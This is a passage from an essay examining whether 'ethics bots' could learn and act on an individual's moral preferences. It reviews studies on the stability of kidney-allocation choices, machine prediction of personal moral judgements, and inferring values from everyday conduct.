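Since *q* is at least one half, 2*q* − 1 is never negative, so predicting the unusual answer can't improve the bot's accuracy. If *q* is 0.86, no bot of this kind can be right more than 86% of the time, however much data or computing power it has. A bot whose input showed that she had slept badly might do better, if her tiredness affected her answers in a regular way.

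Two of her own answers agree when both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

Her answer on Monday would therefore predict her answer on Tuesday only about 76% of the time. A bot that had worked out her usual answer would predict better than that, at 86%. A bot that scores 76% against a single set of answers to questions like this has done as well as she would by taking the survey again.

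The 86% is an average, so the ceiling is higher for some people and lower for others. The measure also slightly overstates stability. Someone who tossed a coin twenty times would usually get one side more often by luck, and would appear about 59% stable on average instead of 50%.

The ceiling for a whole day's decisions could be much higher. If nine decisions in ten were as easy as the easy kidney pairs and one was as hard as the hard ones, the ceiling would be nearly 98%. But almost everyone chose the same patient on the easy pairs, so a machine with no information about its owner would do just as well on them as an ethics bot. The bot is useful only on questions where people differ, and people's answers are least stable on those questions.

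Even on the pair that split participants 53 to 47, a bot has plenty to learn. A bot that always guessed the more popular answer would be right 53% of the time, while one that guessed each person's usual answer would be right about 86% of the time. The 33-point difference comes entirely from individual preferences that lasted for the two weeks of the study.

### A person compared with a stranger

The choices that were not repeated gave a less encouraging result. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate program on each person's answers from each session, then had the programs judge every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two programs trained on different sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for programs trained on two different people. If people agreed with their own earlier judgments only about six percentage points more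 often than with a stranger's, a bot would have little to learn about any one person's morality in particular.

Some of the disagreement comes from the programs, because 60 answers are not enough to determine how someone decides. The researchers checked this by inventing a participant who always followed the same order of priorities. Programs trained on different sessions of this participant's answers still agreed on only 88.6% of the pairs. The real participants therefore fell about nine points short of what perfect consistency would have produced, although they were about twenty points short of 100%.

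The comparison with strangers is also slightly biased against the idea that people have stable moral preferences. To compare two people, the researchers trained each program on all of a person's sessions, which gave it up to ten times as much data as a program trained on a single session. More data makes a program less erratic, so the programs used to compare strangers had an advantage. With equal amounts of data, the gap between a person and a stranger would probably have been wider.

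### What the participants said they were doing

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* helps explain why these choices are hard to model. Interviewers gave 20 participants two of the hard pairs from the earlier research and asked them to explain their choices. Most said their method was closest to giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights, but none could say exactly what the weights were.

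But many participants weighed factors in ways that simple addition can't represent. One thought losing a parent was so terrible that it made no difference whether the patient had one child or two. Several ignored differences they considered small, such as two years on the waiting list. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar, and others cared about a patient's children only if the children were young.

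Suppose a man gives three points to any patient with children, however many, and one point for every five years of life gained. Patient A has one child and would gain ten years, which makes five points. Patient B has three children and would gain five years, which makes four. He would choose A whatever day he was asked. A program that instead adds two points for each child would give A four points and B seven, so it would always choose B. The program would be wrong because it assumed that each additional child matters to him, but its errors might be mistaken for a sign that his preferences are too unstable to learn.

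A program made of if-then rules could handle the children in this example, but the researchers expect that covering every situation would take an impractical number of rules, and that the rules would have to differ for each person. They suggest combining rules with a points system.

A better program wouldn't solve everything, though. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, but began to treat it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be while comparing two patients. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said they might decide differently if they knew more.

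### Noise, changes of mind and preferences made while choosing

The woman who stopped for a hitchhiker on Monday but not on Thursday may have been in a bad mood that day. She may have heard about a robbery on Wednesday and decided to stop picking up strangers. Or she may never have had a view about hitchhikers, and decided each time based on whatever struck her first. A bot should respond differently in each case.

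If the cause was her mood, the change is noise, and the bot should mostly ignore it. Repeated observations help a lot. If she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, a single observation will identify it 86% of the time, but the majority of five will do so about 98% of the time, so the bot could be more consistent than she is.

If she has changed her mind, the bot should give more weight to her recent choices. If it averaged all her choices, a record of stopping for forty hitchhikers would keep the car stopping until she had refused many times. But if the bot favours recent choices when she is only in a bad mood, it will change her car's behaviour every time she has a bad day.

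Psychologists call the remaining possibility preference construction, which means that people form a preference while choosing rather than already having one. Earlier evidence then couldn't reveal a user's preference, because she didn't have one. The bot could ask her, but the way it asked might influence the preference she formed, and if it acted without asking, it would be choosing for her. Sparrow's Adam, who is trying to decide whether to let the doctors stop treating his father, may not yet have a preference.

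Keswani and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by grouping their 404 participants according to the stability of each person's answers and the agreement between programs trained on that person's different sessions. Programs trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For a single program trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

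Unsurprisingly, inconsistent people are harder to predict. For the least stable group, prediction errors also became more frequent as time passed after training, in three out of four tests. If these people's answers had only contained a constant amount of noise, a program would have been equally unreliable every day. So at least some of them were probably changing how they decided, although they might also have become more careless as the study went on. All of this happened within about two weeks, and the researchers expect larger changes over longer periods.

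The more stable participants also changed over the sessions, relying increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really cared about, in which case a bot should learn from their later answers. Or they may have been tired of comparing kidney patients and looking for a shortcut, in which case it should learn from the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle this from the choices alone, and they want future studies to collect people's reasons as well. Their conclusion poses a difficulty for the Etzionis' plan to rely on conduct.

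### Whether values stand still

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, think that variation of this kind undermines a whole class of proposals. Their target is an advisor that the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu had proposed, which would ask users for their moral principles and tell them what those principles required. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

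1. The advisor needs a single set of values that stays the same across time and situations.
2. People's moral values vary with their experiences, with what they see in the media, and with how someone describes the choice to them.
3. People build their preferences as they need them, so there is no moment when they could give the advisor their true values.
4. This flexibility is useful, because people need to respond to situations they have never met before.
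5. So the advisor would be correcting something that isn't a fault.

They give the example of watching the video of George Floyd's murder, which might change someone's values in a few minutes. The user could update the advisor afterwards, but people often don't notice exactly when their values have shifted, and they may act on out-of-date advice before they update it.

An ethics bot is less vulnerable to this problem than Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, because it doesn't need its owner to declare her values when she sets it up and can keep learning from what she does. It can also learn some kinds of variation. A man who gives lifts only when it is raining has a stable preference, even though his conduct varies with the weather. The difficulty for a bot is variation that remains when the situation is the same. The kidney studies suggest that there is a moderate amount of this on hard questions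 and very little on easy ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that an advisor that learned each person's priorities in every situation might as well count as artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. But a bot doesn't have to cover every situation to be useful. It can act in the ones it has good evidence about and leave the rest to its owner.

Regular updating would still lag behind a sudden change in values. After the owner watches the video, her bot may keep following her old values until she has made enough new choices to correct it. She can override it, but only if she notices what it is doing. The bot would still have to distinguish an override that reflects a change of mind from one that reflects a passing mood.

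### The surgeon at three in the morning

Another reply is that a bot shouldn't try to match all of its owner's judgements. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and told that a kidney had become available. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients should get it. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of the patients better than others.

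They would train a program on the surgeon's own answers to hundreds of imaginary cases, then have it predict what he would say if he were informed, rational and unbiased. Such a judgement expresses his idealised preference, the one he would have without the ignorance, confusion and prejudice that he himself regards as sources of error. They compare this preference to a speaker's knowledge of grammar, which he keeps even when he is tired and garbles a sentence. The surgeon would still make the decision, but if the program disagreed with him, he would have a reason to think again or call a colleague.

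Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that people judge the same act differently on different days, and they treat this as something to correct for. They would measure how much ignorance matters by giving people different amounts of information and seeing how their judgements changed, and how much confusion matters by varying the number of features people had to consider at once.

This is an attractive way to handle noise in people's judgements. If someone judges a case differently at 3 a.m. than after breakfast, most people would want their machines to follow the judgement made after breakfast. It also works for the driver who unknowingly stops almost only for white hitchhikers, since he would reject that bias if he knew about it.

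Appealing to what people would prefer if they were informed and had time to think works less well for close calls. Participants in the kidney studies had all the relevant details and as long as they liked to decide, and they took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones. This suggests that haste is not the main problem, although a few extra seconds is hardly prolonged reflection, and more thought might still settle their answers. Two people who start with the same values and learn the same facts in a different order might also reach different considered views, and so might one person on two occasions.

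An idealised preference is also harder to check. If the program recommends a patient whom the surgeon would not have chosen, the surgeon may have been biased or the program may be wrong, and his actual answer can't show which. One could ask him the next day, after he has read the charts, whether he agrees with the recommendation.

### Close calls and what they cost

Instability would make ethics bots impossible if it were severe and affected most moral choices, but the evidence suggests it is milder than that. Most people have a usual answer even to hard questions, and a bot could learn it. Some people have no usual answer to some questions, and in those cases the objection is correct. If a woman picks each of two patients half the time, a bot that reported a preference between them would be wrong, even if it had observed her for years.

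This may not matter much for an ordinary purchase. The shopper choosing between ordinary and cleaner fuel would find the two equally good if she were willing to pay 20 cents to avoid a kilogram of carbon dioxide. If she would pay 22 cents, the cleaner fuel is better, but only by 60 cents a tank. She might well choose differently from week to week, and the bot would often predict her choice wrongly, but its mistakes would leave her almost no worse off by her own standards.

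However, a choice can be close because someone is torn rather than indifferent. One participant in the interview study chose the patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A small advantage for one patient, such as one more month of life, should settle the choice for someone who is indifferent, but probably not for someone who is torn. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg let people on their website flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. This gives those who are indifferent a way to say so, but someone who is torn might refuse to use it. Boerstler and colleagues point out that even when the person deciding is indifferent, the patients still care who is chosen.

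So a bot needs to detect close calls. The kidney studies suggest that it could, at least roughly, because people's choices were less stable when their own weights scored the two patients almost equally. The bot could decide the clear cases itself, choose either option in close cases with trivial stakes, and hand back close cases with serious stakes. But the more decisions it hands back, the less work it saves its owner, and someone who is undecided about a great many things would answer almost as many questions as she would without a bot.

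## How well machines predict a person's moral choices from earlier answers

A bot that leaves close decisions to its owner still has to get the others right. The simplest way to test this is to ask someone a series of moral questions and have a program predict her answers to more questions of the same kind. Success would meet only one requirement for an ethics bot, predicting moral choices, because the program learns from her survey answers and not from how she lives.

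A high score can also mean very little, because when most people give the same answers, a program can do well without any information about the person answering. Scores should therefore be compared with the score a program would get by always predicting the majority answer, which several studies don't report.

### A weight for each feature

Most of these programs learn from pairwise choices, in which a person picks one of two options. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical question from the kidney research. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years for a kidney. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Either would gain 25 years of life.

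The program gives each feature a weight and adds up the differences between the patients. Suppose a woman's weights are 0.02 for each weekly hour of work, 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.4 for each elderly dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting. (These weights are invented.) Patient A's lead over patient B is then

*d* = 0.02 × (10 − 30) + 0.1 × (25 − 25) + 0.4 × (3 − 0) + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = −0.4 + 0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.6

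A standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns this lead into a probability:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

When A leads by 1.6, the probability that she will choose A is about 83%, so the program predicts A. If the two patients had equal scores, the probability would be 50%, which fits the finding that people waver most when their own weights nearly balance. If a man gave each hour of work a weight of 0.15 and otherwise agreed with her, A would score one point lower than B. The program would give him a 27% chance of choosing A, and predict B.

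The program estimates these weights from the person's answers. It starts with a guess and adjusts the weights to make those answers as probable as possible. If the woman chose B against the program's prediction, it would raise the weight on work or lower the weights on dependents and waiting. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights to keep a handful of answers from producing an extreme estimate of someone's priorities. They can also replace the weighted sum with a small neural network or a decision tree, which is a series of if-then questions.

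### Fitting 1.3 million voters

The largest exercise of this kind used the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues analysed 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). From each person's choices, they estimated how much weight that person gave to features such as the number of victims and their age, health and species. They then combined these weights into one model of the whole group, so that a car in a new emergency could pick the outcome the group would find least bad.

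This showed that computing a separate model for each of a million people is practical, but not that the models were right about those people. Noothigattu and colleagues checked their method on simulated voters, whose true preferences they had chosen themselves. They couldn't check it the same way on real voters, whose true preferences are unknown. A model can also fit a voter's past answers perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones. If she has given 14 answers and the model has 14 or more weights to adjust, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce every answer, even if she chose each one by tossing a coin. To test the model, the researchers would have to hide some of her answers, fit the weights to the others, and see whether the model predicted the hidden ones.

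In any case, their aim differed from that of an ethics bot, which has to keep its owner's idiosyncrasies, mistaken or not. They quote with approval the hope that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" will cancel out when a system combines many people's views.

Other papers have tested models on Moral Machine answers left out of training. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) trained models on 80% of the data it used and tested them on the rest, but these models describe respondents in general, not individuals. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) comes closer to what an ethics bot needs. It took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents and tested its predictions on answers that were not used to train the model.

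Because thirteen answers are very few, the researchers assumed that each respondent's weights were probably close to other people's. The model started from typical weights and adjusted them only as far as a respondent's own answers justified. Its accuracy rose as the researchers added respondents, because the extra data improved its estimate of the typical weights. A version that treated each person in isolation did not improve, since it made no use of other people's answers. The full model also did better than a version that used only the group's weights. This last comparison matters most for an ethics bot, because it suggests that even a dozen answers contain information about the individual that a program can use.

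### Twenty answers about kidneys

Language models could plausibly do much better, since they are trained on a great deal of text about people and their values. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one could learn a person's moral preferences from a few examples. It used answers collected for *Indecision Modeling* (2020), in which each participant made 40 choices, each between two patients. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and these details were set at random, so every participant saw a different series.

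For each of 132 people, the researchers showed a language model 20 of the person's answers and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They also had it predict without seeing any answers, to measure how much the examples helped. For comparison, they fitted a small neural network and a decision tree to the same 20 answers. They did this separately for participants who had to choose a patient and participants who could flip a coin instead. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

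| Program | Must choose: no examples | Must choose: 20 examples | Coin allowed: no examples | Coin allowed: 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
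| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

When participants had to choose a patient, the eight language models' average accuracy in predicting the choice was 58.6% without examples and 58.4% with them, where chance is 50%. The small network, which has 48 units in its two hidden layers and was not trained on text, beat the best language model by 18 points. So the 20 answers contained enough information for fairly good predictions, but the language models failed to use it.

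One possible explanation is that the language models already had firm priorities. In another of the study's experiments, many gave more weight to how much a patient drank than to the patient's age, while people generally did the reverse. Twenty examples in a prompt may not be enough to change a strong priority like that.

The failure seems to come from prompting rather than from language models as such. Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller models by training them further on people's answers. One, Qwen3-14B, went from 58.0% to 76.7% when participants had to choose. But this training pooled everyone's answers, so it taught the models what people tend to say rather than what any particular person would say.

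The eight prompted models all date from 2024 or 2025, and current models are far more capable. The examples helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest of the eight, the most, by nearly six points when participants had to choose and seven when they could flip a coin. This may mean that later models would do better, or it may be chance, since only eight models were tested. Repeating the test would take little more than the original answers and access to a newer model.

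### How much of the 82% is personal

The study doesn't report how often the majority answer would have been right about these people, so the network's 82.4% is hard to interpret. In another part of the study, people answered 14 fixed questions about kidney patients. There, 17.3% of answers went against the majority, so a program that always predicted the majority answer would have been right 82.7% of the time. Nine of the 14 questions were easier than most because the patients differed in only one respect, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a program could reach 82% on some kidney questions without any information about the person answering.

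The fine-tuning experiment provides a better comparison. Dickerson and colleagues fitted a network and a decision tree to pooled answers, 30 from each participant, and tested them on each participant's last ten. The pooled programs were given only the descriptions of the patients, not who was answering, so they could learn at most what people in general would say about a given pair. That makes them a rough substitute for the majority answer. Their scores are shown below, beside those of the programs fitted to one person's 20 answers.

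| Program | Must choose: pooled | Must choose: personal | Coin allowed: pooled | Coin allowed: personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.6 | 76.6 | 64.4 | 71.1 |
| Small neural network | 76.6 | 82.4 | 66.6 | 76.1 |

When participants had to choose a patient, the personal network beat the pooled one by about six points, although it had learned from 20 answers and the pooled one from 3,960. But the personal tree did slightly worse than the pooled tree, perhaps because 20 answers are too few to build a good one. The comparison is also a little unfair in both directions, since the pooled programs learned from more answers per person and were tested on different questions.

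Most of the network's success therefore probably came from preferences that people share. If a program can reach about 77% by knowing people in general, then knowing the individual corrected roughly a quarter of the remaining mistakes. That gain is real, but much smaller than the difference between 82% and the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody asked these participants the same question twice, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown, and some of the remaining mistakes may have been unavoidable.

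Personal information helped more when participants could flip a coin, with the personal network beating the pooled one by almost ten points. One likely reason is that people differ a great deal in how willing they are to leave such a decision to chance. Of the 150 people recruited for the coin group in *Indecision Modeling*, 26 never used the coin. If someone has made 20 difficult choices without flipping it, a program with that record can guess that they won't flip it next time, but a pooled program can't distinguish them from someone who flips constantly.

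This is encouraging for a bot that has to know when to leave a decision to its owner. The fine-tuned language models are less encouraging. They flipped the coin about as often as people do, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped. A bot with these error rates would often consult its owner about decisions she found easy and make the hard ones without her.

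### Everyday dilemmas

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used cases closer to ordinary life than patients described by three numbers. They gave 450 people everyday moral dilemmas written in English and asked which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". Each person answered 20 questions.

Actions described in plain English don't come with features to put weights on. The usual solution is to have a language model turn each action into a long list of numbers, in this case 4,096, but 20 answers are too few to determine that many weights. So the researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each action in many pairs, group the reasons into ten themes (including moral integrity, social harmony, efficiency and privacy), and score the actions on each theme. A simple statistical program then had only ten weights to learn for each person.

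This method divides the work differently from the kidney study. The language model supplies considerations that might matter to anyone, and the statistical program estimates how much each one matters to a particular person. To test this, the researchers hid one answer at a time and predicted it from the others. For the 153 people who only made choices, predictions from the ten themes were 8.1 percentage points more accurate than predictions from ten random mixtures of the same 4,096 numbers.

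Random mixtures are a weak baseline, however. If nearly everyone favours moral integrity, a program that scores actions for integrity will soon learn this preference from any person's answers, and its predictions will improve even if it learns nothing distinctive about that person. The study's main comparisons don't include simply predicting the majority answer, so the 8.1-point difference is good evidence that meaningful features help but only weak evidence that the program captured individual differences.

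The other participants could also correct the program. After each choice, it showed them what it would infer from that choice, for instance that they cared about keeping personal matters private. Accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points in the group that could accept or remove each inference, and by 2.3 points in the group that could change its strength. An owner who won't fill in a hundred settings might still be willing to correct her bot now and then.

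Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the same experiment with films, so their results bear on the Etzionis' worry that programs can't even predict which film someone would enjoy. The ten themes for films (such as suspense and emotional depth) raised accuracy by 6.8 points, slightly less than the themes for moral dilemmas did. This gives no support to the idea that the method works for taste but fails for morals. It also doesn't show that moral choices are easier to predict than taste in films, since both figures are gains over a weak baseline.

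When people accepted or removed the program's inferences about their taste in films, its predictions got no better. Yet these people clearly preferred the resulting description of themselves to the one the program had drawn up alone. This should worry anyone who wants owners to check their bots, since people may endorse an account of their preferences because they helped produce it or because it flatters them, and not because it predicts what they will choose.

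### Twenty-three readers of tweets

The clearest case of a personal model beating a shared one comes from a different kind of task. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained readers had labelled for moral content. For each of five areas of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), a reader decided whether the tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Readers often disagreed, and the program had to predict each reader's labels.

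The researchers measured performance with the macro F1 score because plain accuracy would be misleading. Only about 9% of the labels for purity recorded any moral content, so a program that always predicted "neither" would be right about 91% of the time. For each of the three labels, macro F1 combines the share of true cases the program found with the share of its guesses that were right, and then averages the three results. Always predicting "neither" for purity would score only about 32 out of 100.

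A language model that gave the same prediction for every reader averaged 62.6 across the five areas. When the researchers added a layer of numbers specific to each reader, the average rose to 72.8. The improvement was largest for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9, and smallest for fairness, from 69.7 to 74.9. All the test tweets were new to the model, so it hadn't memorised anyone's labels for them.

The shared model serves much the same purpose here as the majority answer, and the personal model scores ten points higher. But the program had a lot of evidence, an average of about 5,600 tweets per reader. An owner answering 20 questions a day would need nine months to supply as much.

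The program also may not have learned about the readers' morals. A simpler version, which recorded only how readily each reader used each label, scored 66.8, accounting for about four of the ten points. Someone who labels many tweets as being about purity may care about purity, or may just have understood the instructions more broadly than the others did. A reader can also recognise that a tweet is about loyalty without valuing loyalty herself. Ren and colleagues have shown that lasting differences between individuals can be learned even where others had treated them as noise, but it is unclear whether the same differences would show up in what these readers chose to do.

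### Asking better questions

If 20 answers give a modest gain and 5,600 a large one, it would help to learn more from each answer. A program can do this by active learning, choosing each question based on what earlier answers leave uncertain. If those answers indicate that a woman will pay $59 for a tank of cleaner fuel but not $62, asking her about $60 is more informative than asking about $40.

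Keswani and colleagues compared active learning with random questions, using simulated people who posed some of the same difficulties as real ones. Some changed their preferences partway through, some gave inconsistent answers, and some decided by rules that the program's model couldn't represent. Active learning still did better when the inconsistency was small and the program's model was roughly right. It did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when there were many features and a person's preferences changed drastically, because it had chosen its questions based on answers that no longer applied. It also lost its advantage when someone decided by if-then rules and the program assumed a weighted sum, because no choice of questions can correct for the wrong kind of model.

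A program can also learn more if people are allowed to say that they can't decide, as *Indecision Modeling* allowed them to do by choosing a coin flip. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that someone torn between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers, for example, may answer arbitrarily if she has to pick, and the program will treat her answer as a preference. In their simulations, allowing people to report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions a program needed, even when it couldn't tell whether they were torn or indifferent. From "I can't decide", the program can infer that the considerations nearly balance, which is more than it learns from most choices.

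Flanigan and Si also prove that some preferences about the whole pattern of decisions can't be detected from separate pairwise choices. Suppose a mother wants to treat her two grown-up children equally. Whether she would lend her car to her son this weekend depends on what she has done for her daughter. If a survey asks only about the son and the weekend, she has to assume something about her daughter or ignore her, and either way her answer doesn't show her concern for equality. A program could therefore predict every answer in the survey correctly and still be wrong about which child she would lend the car to.

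### Simulated people and absent patients

Interviews are a richer source than survey choices. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with each of 1,052 Americans, and had it answer survey questions as each of them would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, the simulated people matched the real ones 85% as accurately as the real ones matched their own answers two weeks later. The raw accuracy was therefore lower than 85%. If someone repeated 80% of her answers, the simulation would have got 68% of them right. Dividing by people's own consistency is fair, since their inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be, but the result still needs comparing with the accuracy of always guessing the majority answer. The survey also covers many topics besides morals.

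Later work on these simulations, called "digital twins", was less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's extensive earlier survey answers, then ran both the twins and the people through 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The personal data helped the twins capture how people differed from each other, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. Most of these questions weren't moral either, but a bot that had to carry preferences from one kind of question to another would face the same difficulty.

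A machine's predictions can also be compared with those of someone who knows the person well, which is a harder test than comparing them with the majority answer. When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what treatment the patient would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, in which the patients answered hypothetical questions and the representatives separately predicted their answers. The representatives, mostly close relatives, were right 68% of the time.

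That figure is lower than most people would expect of their own families, and it has made some ethicists hopeful about machines. A patient preference predictor would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writings and medical records. They argued that it was feasible but did not test one against relatives. Accuracy of 82% on kidney questions would not show that a machine could predict a patient's wishes better than relatives do, because the questions are different and some sets of questions are easier to predict.

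## Reading moral preferences from everyday conduct and acting on them

The programs that predict kidney choices learn from what people say about imaginary patients, whereas the Etzionis wanted their bot to learn from its owner's conduct. Their plan assumes that conduct is a better guide to people's values than the attitudes they profess, as with the man who claimed to attend church while his car was at the golf course. It also assumes that people bring the same values to shopping, driving and giving, so that a bot can learn in one area and act in another. Either assumption could be true without the other. For example, a bot might infer a woman's values correctly from her shopping but fail to predict how she wants her car to behave.

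### The golfer's phone

The economist Devin Pope has tested something close to the golfer example. In a 2024 working paper, he used smartphone location data from over two million Americans to estimate how often they went to a place of worship. About 22% of Americans say in surveys that they go weekly, but in the phone data the figure was about 5%. Some people no doubt leave their phones at home, but a great many would have to do so to explain the gap. If the question is only what people do, the Etzionis are right not to rely on what people say they do.

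Inferring people's values from their movements is harder. In 2019 Kyriaki Kalimeri and colleagues studied 7,633 people who closely resembled the US population in age, income and education. The participants filled in standard questionnaires about their moral concerns and basic values, and let the researchers record their web browsing and smartphone use. Programs trained on these records predicted demographic facts such as age and gender well, but were worse at predicting moral concerns and values. The researchers concluded that such records were still far from revealing an individual's psychology.

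Programs have done better with personality. In 2015 Wu Youyou and colleagues predicted people's personality traits from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings of themselves, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their friends. But people like pages partly for others to see, so they are less candid in their likes than in their spending. The study also predicted traits such as being outgoing or conscientious, which aren't moral preferences.

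Both studies scored their programs against questionnaire answers, which makes them hard to use as a test of the Etzionis' first assumption. Suppose a man's browsing suggests that he cares little about strangers, but he ticks a box to say he cares a great deal. The study would count this as the program's error, whereas the Etzionis would suspect that the man's answer was wrong. The studies measure how well conduct predicts professed attitudes, and they can't show which of the two is the better guide. Testing that would require comparing what people say with something else they do.

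### One mouse or five

In 2018 the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets made such a comparison. Their participants answered hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They later came to a laboratory and saw two cages, one holding a single mouse and the other five. A machine would give the five mice a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that.

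Of those who faced the real cages, 84% pressed the button. When the researchers only described the situation to another group, 66% said they would press it. Participants' answers to the earlier dilemmas gave some indication of how they would feel about the decision but didn't predict what they would do.

This counts against building a bot from a questionnaire, though perhaps less than it seems to. The earlier dilemmas were about killing people and the real one was about hurting mice, so the answers had to carry over from people to mice as well as from hypothetical choices to real ones. Nobody faced both the real and the hypothetical version of the mouse dilemma. If the two groups were alike, the figures of 84% and 66% are compatible with anywhere from 50% to 82% of people doing what they would have said.

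The experiment also does not directly support learning from conduct. It shows that answers to one set of questions were a poor guide to one action. To test whether past conduct would have been a better guide, the researchers would have needed a record of how participants had behaved elsewhere, such as whether they ate meat or kept pets.

### Does honesty carry over?

The best-known evidence on whether people behave consistently from one area to another comes from the 1920s. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings, for instance by copying answers in class or keeping coins that belonged to someone else. The correlation between a child's behaviour on one test and on another averaged only a little over 0.2, so a child who cheated in class was only slightly more likely than the others to steal.

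We can work out what this would mean for a bot. Suppose that every kind of moral conduct has a correlation of 0.2 with every other kind, because a single underlying trait, such as honesty, influences them all a little. If the bot has observed *n* different kinds of conduct and averages them, the correlation between that average and a new kind of conduct is

0.2√*n* / √(1 + 0.2(*n* − 1))

The correlation between the bot's prediction and the new choice is 0.2 when the bot observes one kind of conduct and 0.38 when it observes ten. However many kinds it observes, the correlation never exceeds √0.2, or about 0.45. If people divide evenly on the new choice and the usual bell curves apply, the bot would guess right 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.2 and 65% of the time with a correlation of 0.45. So even after watching someone shop, give and vote for decades, it could still be wrong about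 her driving about a third of the time.

The same bot would be quite good at judging who is more honest overall, because the peculiarities of each situation average out over many actions. But a car needs an instruction for one particular choice, so being right on average isn't enough.

Adults may be more consistent than children, and buying recycled paper probably has more in common with buying cleaner fuel than copying has with stealing. A bot would also do much better once it had seen its owner make a few choices of the new kind. The calculation limits only what the bot can do before then, but that is when the Etzionis most wanted its help.

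### An exoskeleton for the digital world

The project that most resembles the Etzionis' proposal is Exosoul, based at the University of L'Aquila in Italy. Its members wrote the post-office scenario, and the project plans to build their "software exoskeleton". Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues set out the design in *Exosoul* (2022). A new user fills in a questionnaire, and the program gives her one of a few ready-made ethical profiles. A proxy (a program that sits between her and the websites and apps she uses) then checks for ethical questions. When one comes up, the proxy sends it to an inference engine, which works out an answer from her profile, and the proxy fills in the form or acts accordingly. The user confirms the choices, and her feedback gradually turns the ready-made profile into a personal one.

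Exosoul covers nearly everything an ethics bot has to do, including the instructions at the end. The main difference is that the Etzionis' bot begins with thousands of items about a person's conduct, while Exosoul begins with a questionnaire and learns from the user's choices later.

In 2022 the team had built only the ready-made profiles. They gave students at their university a questionnaire that took about fifteen minutes, and analysed the answers of 317 of them, with an average age of 20 and a half. It measured seven things:

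- idealism, here meaning a commitment to never harming others;
- relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the situation;
- honesty and humility;
- conscientiousness;
- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people;
- narcissism;
- normativism, which covers respect for law, order and outside standards.

A clustering program, which puts people with similar scores together, found two groups. The researchers called the 210 students in one group "virtuous" and the 107 in the other "opportunist". The opportunists scored higher on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism and lower on idealism, honesty and conscientiousness. The groups didn't differ on normativism.

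### What 98.1% means

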